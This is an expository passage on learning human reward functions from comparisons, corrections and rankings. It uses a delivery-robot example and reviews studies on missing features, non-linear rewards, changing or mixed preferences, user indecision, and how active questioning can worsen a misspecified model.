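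In one favourable case, FaST learned the weights of Grog, a half-orc barbarian in the DnD dataset. Grog likes direct and aggressive action, which GPT-4o rarely included among the possible responses. Even the options chosen for him scored only 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited him, compared with an average of 3.46 across all the characters. After FaST had learned his weights from these poor options, the new responses it wrote scored 3.30. The judge preferred them to the chosen options 71% of the time, compared with 59% for the average character. FaST could extrapolate because it learned which qualities Grog liked from his own choices and did not adjust his weights towards a population average. This result covers a single fictional character, and one language model made his choices while another judged the responses.

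## When the user does not fit the model

The methods described so far assume that the designer has listed the right features and that reward is a weighted sum of them. They also assume that the user has one set of weights that stays the same while they answer, and makes mistakes according to the choice model. Any of these assumptions can be wrong for a real user. More answers usually reduce uncertainty about the weights, but when an assumption is wrong, they can make the system more confident in a bad estimate.

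### A missing feature

Suppose the delivery robot's user has weights of 0.8 for speed, 0.6 for clearance and −0.8 for noise, but the robot has no feature for noise. It asks ten questions in which the options have the same speed and clearance as A and B, and the fast option always makes three more units of noise. The true reward gap of A over B is 1.6 − 1.2 − 2.4 = −2.0, the same as for a user who cares only about clearance.

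The user therefore picks B 88% of the time. If nine of the ten answers are B, a robot that started with its four equally likely candidates and β = 1 gives 90% probability to the weights (0, 1) and 0.4% to (0.8, 0.6). In the new building, where all three routes are equally noisy, it takes the careful route, and the user gets 0.60 instead of 0.96. More questions of the same kind would make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

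*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar failure when a robot learns from corrections. A person pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot wrongly infers that she wants it near the table.

Their method detects such cases by looking for wasted effort. If the person had wanted the arm closer to the table, she could have pushed it straight down. The robot computes the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

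β = k / (2 × (size of actual push² − size of gentlest push²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, 7 for an arm with seven joints. If the squared sizes are 10 and 9, the estimate is 3.5. If they are 10 and 2, it is 0.44, which suggests that she was correcting something the robot doesn't represent. The robot converts the estimate into a probability that the correction was relevant to its features, and learns less from the correction when this probability is low.

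Twelve people each corrected one chosen feature of a robot arm's motion: its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated β as if the robot's model included only some of these features. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the model included the corrected feature (p = .0017), and close to zero when it didn't. Corrections to a missing feature still changed the included features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false. However, estimates varied widely when the model included the corrected feature, so the method may also ignore a clumsy push that the robot should have learned from.

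A comparison involves no push, so the robot has to look for inconsistency across several answers. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that keeps a joint belief over the weights and β. If no weights explain the person's behaviour well, the belief shifts towards low values of β. The method was tested on demonstrations and corrections, but the same update works for comparisons.

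Suppose the slow option is the noisy one in half of the delivery robot's questions. The user picks the fast option 94% of the time in that half and 12% of the time in the other. Speed and clearance are the same in both halves, so no candidate predicts this difference. In the original ten questions, speed and noise always rose together, so the weights (0, 1) explained the answers perfectly and β did not reveal the problem.

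Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with a richer set of possible rewards, and say that only much more human input can solve it. A low β also doesn't show which feature is missing. The robot has to ask about it, perhaps in words, and then learn its weight. By the counting limit, learning an additional weight takes about 3.4 bits. At 0.25 bits per answer, that is 14 answers, more than the budget of ten.

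### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A user may want a robot to move at 5 metres per second, neither faster nor slower. Adding the square of speed as a feature lets the model represent this preference. But adding the squares and products of all the features turns four features into 14, and raises the information needed to locate the weights to within 0.1 radian from 12 bits to about 46.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, drop the weights and keep a belief over the reward function itself. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The designer specifies how strongly the rewards of two trajectories are related, which here depends on the distance between their features:

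similarity = exp(−θ × distance²)

The constant θ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the user prefers a shot at 5 metres per second to one at 8, the estimated reward also rises for shots at 4.9 and 5.1, but hardly changes for shots at 1. Because each answer mainly affects the estimate for similar shots, the reward can peak at any speed. The researchers also subtract a small correction that fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero, because comparisons give information only about differences in reward.

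After each answer, the system approximates the new belief with another Gaussian process and picks the next comparison by information gain. Two identical options provably score zero, so this method avoids the main flaw of volume removal.

In a user study, ten people taught a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf. Each person gave the eight targets different scores, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the range, so a target in the middle can never be the best one under such a reward. Each method used 15 questions.

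| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The active Gaussian process did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < .05). The researchers chose a task that a linear reward in these features could not solve, so the result shows how much harm a poorly fitting linear model can do, but not how often this happens. They also measured accuracy with only five test questions per person.

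In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model needed fewer questions to learn it, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The Gaussian process also needs a short list of features, because the system learns mainly about similar trajectories from each answer. If an answer is useful across a fifth of each feature's range, there are 25 regions to cover with two features and 390,625 with eight. Bıyık and colleagues suggest estimating how likely the reward is to be linear and choosing questions accordingly, but leave this to future work.

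### Weights that change

Someone who usually drives calmly may become impatient after another car cuts in front of them. A system that assumes constant weights treats this change as noise and learns a compromise that may suit neither mood.

Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, learn a separate weight vector for each mood. Each of their queries is a chain of three clips. The first sets the scene, the second offers two ways to continue, and the third offers two continuations of whichever option the user picked. An event in one clip can therefore change the user's mood in the next. With two moods, the simplest version of the model is

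P(mood 1 in the next clip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v·Φ))

where Φ holds the features of the clip the user has just watched, and v is a third hidden vector that describes what triggers each mood.

With five features, the system has to learn 15 numbers instead of five. Locating all three vectors to within 0.1 radian would take about 47 bits, and each chain provides at most two, so even perfect users would have to answer at least 24 chains. The researchers ran the simulations for far longer, with 600 queries for users who made no mistakes and 2,000 for noisy users. Learning was slowest for v and faster for a mood that occurred more often.

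Ten people in a driving study then rated trajectories based on their learned weights significantly higher than those based on altered weights. But each person's two learned weight vectors were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%, and Basu and colleagues found no significant effect of mood on the ratings. They suggest that legal driving leaves little room for different preferences, and that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. The study therefore doesn't show that drivers' weights change, or that the method would detect such a change.

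A simpler way to handle reward weights that change over time is to count older answers less. If each answer counts for 10% less with every later question, ten answers provide as much evidence as about 6.5 answers at full strength. If the user's weights are stable, this method loses about a third of the evidence.

### Several sets of weights at once

Answers can also come from more than one set of weights, in no particular order, for example when two people share a robot. Suppose half the answers come from someone with weights (1, 0) and half from someone with (0, 1), both with β = 1. The table compares this pair with one unreliable person who wants a balance of speed and clearance.

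| Answer about A, B and C | Two people, half the answers each | One person, weights (0.71, 0.71), β = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | 50% | 50% |
| Picks A over C | 44% | 44% |
| Picks B over C | 44% | 44% |
| Ranks C first of three | 30% | 39% |
| Ranks C second | 51% | 34% |
| Ranks C last | 19% | 27% |

No number of comparisons among these three trajectories can distinguish the two cases. The robot would conclude that it serves one indecisive person and carry out C, the same compromise it reached by pooling many users' answers. Rankings can reveal the mixture because each ranking comes from one person, and both people usually put C in the middle.

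Basu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that comparisons of two options can't in general recover a mixture. Myers and colleagues therefore learn several reward functions from rankings, and Bıyık combines this approach with active questioning in his thesis. But one ranking of A, B and C provides on average only 0.086 bits of evidence for the mixture over the single person, so the robot would need about 50 rankings to reach odds of 20 to 1. Other trajectories might distinguish the two cases faster, but ten questions will rarely be enough to discover a second set of weights and then learn both.

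### Priorities that comparisons cannot reveal

Flanigan and Si identify a problem that even unlimited comparisons can't solve. They start from internal pluralism, the idea that one person judges decisions by several priorities that may conflict. Some of these priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions and can't be applied to one decision at a time.

In the paper's example, a system allocates two goods between two people, one of whom is the user's relative. Suppose fairness has a weight of 0.9 and is worth 1 if each person gets one good and 0 otherwise. Helping the relative has a weight of 0.1 and is worth the share of goods the relative receives. Splitting the goods then gives a total reward of 0.95, and giving both to the relative gives 0.10.

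Suppose the system asks the user whether a relative or another person should get the first of two goods. Fairness favours the other person if the relative will also get the second good, and favours the relative equally strongly if the other person will get it. The question doesn't specify who gets the second good, so for a user who considers both possibilities, fairness cancels out and the user answers based only on the family tie. The same happens when the system asks about the second good. The system concludes that the user cares only about family and gives both goods to the relative.

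Flanigan and Si prove that no algorithm can recover the weight of such a priority from these comparisons alone. The proof requires the evidence on the two sides to balance exactly. When it doesn't, the answers contain some information, but a standard system can misread it. For example, if the user wants one person to get slightly more than half of the goods, every question slightly favours that person, and the system may give them everything.

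A real user might assume that the other good will go to the other person, and answer accordingly. But the system doesn't observe that assumption, so it still can't interpret the answer correctly.

The solution is to ask about whole patterns of decisions. One question comparing "one each" with "both to the relative" reveals the preference directly. A delivery robot that serves two offices could likewise treat a week of deliveries as one trajectory, with a feature for how evenly the first deliveries of the day are split between the offices. This doesn't necessarily take more questions, but each one takes longer to understand, and ten two-way decisions already produce 1,024 patterns. Flanigan and Si also propose asking users to describe their priorities in words and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons, but they leave the full development of this method to future work.

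### Errors that do not follow the choice model

Even with the right features and weights, a system can misjudge how reliable an answer is. This matters especially when it combines interaction modes, because someone who compares motions well may be poor at demonstrating them. In the soup task, suppose Ana, who cares only about speed, tries to demonstrate rush but produces gentle because the arm is hard to move. Her demonstration favours Ben by 1.3 to 1 if the robot assumes β = 0.3 for demonstrations, by 4 to 1 if it assumes β = 1, and by 226 to 1 if it assumes β = 3.

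If Ana then picks rush over gentle in a comparison with β = 1, her answer favours her weights by 3.8 to 1. The robot would need five such answers to outweigh a demonstration it had interpreted with β = 3. A single wrong value of β can therefore use up half a ten-question budget.

The obvious fix is to estimate β separately for each mode. The values can differ a lot: in the pilot by Basu, Singhal and Dragan, β was more than three times as high when users also named the feature behind their choice. But estimating β for one person takes many answers. If the designer knows the person's true weights and every test comparison has a reward gap of 1, ten answers from someone with β = 1 give an estimate with a standard error of 0.7. A hundred answers reduce it to 0.23. It is more practical to estimate β from other people in advance and allow some uncertainty around it.

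Learning β together with the weights, as Bobu and colleagues do, keeps the robot from trusting bad answers too much. But a low β could mean that the user is careless, that a feature is missing, or that the reward isn't linear. These need different remedies, and β alone doesn't show which one is needed.

A user may also judge something other than the total reward of a trajectory, such as how well the robot handled its situation. Suppose one clip starts in an empty corridor, where the best possible reward is 2.0, and the robot swerves carelessly and earns 1.5. Another clip starts in a crowd, where the best possible reward is 1.0, and the robot earns all of it. The choice model predicts that this user will favour the first clip, but the user will favour the second, and the robot may then learn to seek out crowds.

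If both clips start in the same situation and show the complete task, the two standards rank them the same way, because the best possible reward is the same for both clips. Asking only about such pairs fixes the problem without extra questions, but it prevents the system from comparing different situations within a question.

The choice model also depends only on the net reward gap, which can hide how hard a decision is. Suppose two features have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In one question, the first option is better by 0.8 on feature 1 and worse by 1.0 on feature 2. In another, it is better by 0.2 on feature 1 and worse by 0.1 on feature 2. The net gap is 0.08 in both questions, so the model predicts the same choice probabilities, even though the first question involves a larger tradeoff and may be harder to answer.

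| | Reward for option 1 | Reward against it | Net gap | Total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trade-off | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Small difference | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With β = 10, the choice model predicts the user will pick option 1 69% of the time for both questions. Flanigan and Si call the first situation conflict and the second indifference, and people may respond to them in ways the model doesn't predict. The researchers examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three comparisons about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight showed such signs in at least two of the three comparisons.

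The researchers then simulated users who had to choose even when undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed the most important feature that clearly favoured one option, and others picked the option most similar to themselves. In all three cases, the learning system assumed the standard choice model and kept asking questions until its estimate stopped changing. Its final weight error was still between 14% and 24% of the maximum. When users followed one feature, the system overestimated their most important weight in 38 of 40 runs.

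Allowing "undecided" as an answer helps only if the system learns from it. With a moderate amount of indecision, a system that learned from undecided answers reduced the weight error below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 for a system that discarded those answers. Forcing users to choose led to an error of 0.16 even when they followed the assumed choice model perfectly. But the simulated users reported indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si warn that real people may overuse the option to avoid thinking.

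### Preferences that form during the questions

Someone who has never thought about how much clearance a delivery robot leaves may start to care about it after watching several clips of near misses. The user's first answers then reflect weights that the user no longer has. The query strategy also partly determines the user's final weights, because it selected the clips.

The evidence on this is thin. The driving study by Basu and colleagues comes closest to testing it, using the first clip in each chain to set the user's mood for the next. It found no significant dependence on mood, but it looked for temporary moods, not lasting changes over a session. In the experiments by Merker and colleagues, a robot intentionally influences the answers by directing the user's attention to one feature, and it remains an open question whether the effect persists afterwards.

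A system could repeat an early question at the end, but one changed answer is weak evidence that the user's weights changed. A user with stable weights gives two different answers to the same question 39% of the time when β = 1 and the reward gap is 1. Researchers could instead show the same questions to two groups in opposite orders. If the learned weights differed systematically between the groups, the order would have affected either the users' preferences or their answers. This test would not use any of the limited questions a system can ask ordinary users.

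If the questions do change people's weights, whether to use the earlier or later weights depends on why they changed, and the answers alone aren't enough to determine that. A user who has learned something true about near misses is probably better served by the later weights. If the clips merely made near misses seem more common than they are, the earlier weights may be better.

### How active questions can make a wrong model worse

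A system that chooses questions by information gain relies on the candidates' predictions. If all the candidates share a false assumption, those predictions may be wrong where the system relies on them most.

The user in the earlier example wants a speed of 5 metres per second, and their reward falls as the square of the distance from 5. The robot considers speeds from 0 to 10 but only two candidate reward functions, one that rises by 1 for every metre per second and one that falls by 1. The most informative question under this model compares 0 with 10. The user finds both equally bad and picks one at random. With β = 1, the robot treats the answer as 22,000-to-1 evidence for one candidate over the other, and then drives at one of the two worst speeds.

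Random questions might compare a speed of 1 with 4, and then 6 with 9. The user would probably pick 4 and then 6, and these answers would cancel out under the linear model. The robot still wouldn't find the right speed, but it would remain uncertain, and the designer could see from the contradiction that the model is wrong.

The mini-golf study fits this explanation, because the linear model's active questions covered only the edges of the range. But Bıyık and colleagues did not test a linear model with random questions, so the linear reward alone could explain the poor final shots. Active selection can also hide a feature missing from the model. For example, if fast routes are also noisier, always comparing the fastest route with the most careful one can hide the effect of noise on the user's choices.

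Keeping a few random questions helps guard against a wrong model and loses little information. Replacing two of the delivery robot's ten active questions with random ones would lose about 0.22 of 2.5 bits, if each question kept its initial value. One user's answers to two random questions won't reliably reveal that the model is wrong, but answers from many users would give the designer data that the model did not select.

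### Can a simple model still act well?

Defenders of the linear model can reply that the weights don't need to be correct as long as the system makes good choices. Flanigan and Si's simulations of forced answers support this, at least on average. The table shows the reward lost as a share of the difference between the best and worst options. The average column covers 300 random decisions, and the other column shows the loss for the most damaging possible decision.

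| How undecided users chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because the learned weights pointed in roughly the right direction. The driving study by Basu and colleagues also gives some support to defenders of the simpler model, because the two sets of weights it learned were so similar that one set would have served each driver about as well. Ten questions may also be too few for a richer model to make use of its extra flexibility.

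However, the simulations of forced answers used linear rewards and gave the system every relevant feature. They therefore support the reply for errors in the choice model, but not for missing features or non-linear rewards. The mini-golf robot's model could not represent most of the good shots, and people rated its final shot 3.4 out of 9.

Worst-case losses matter most when many good decisions can't offset one bad one. A designer can reduce these losses by having the system check with the user before an unusual or irreversible choice, which means saving some of the ten questions for those checks.
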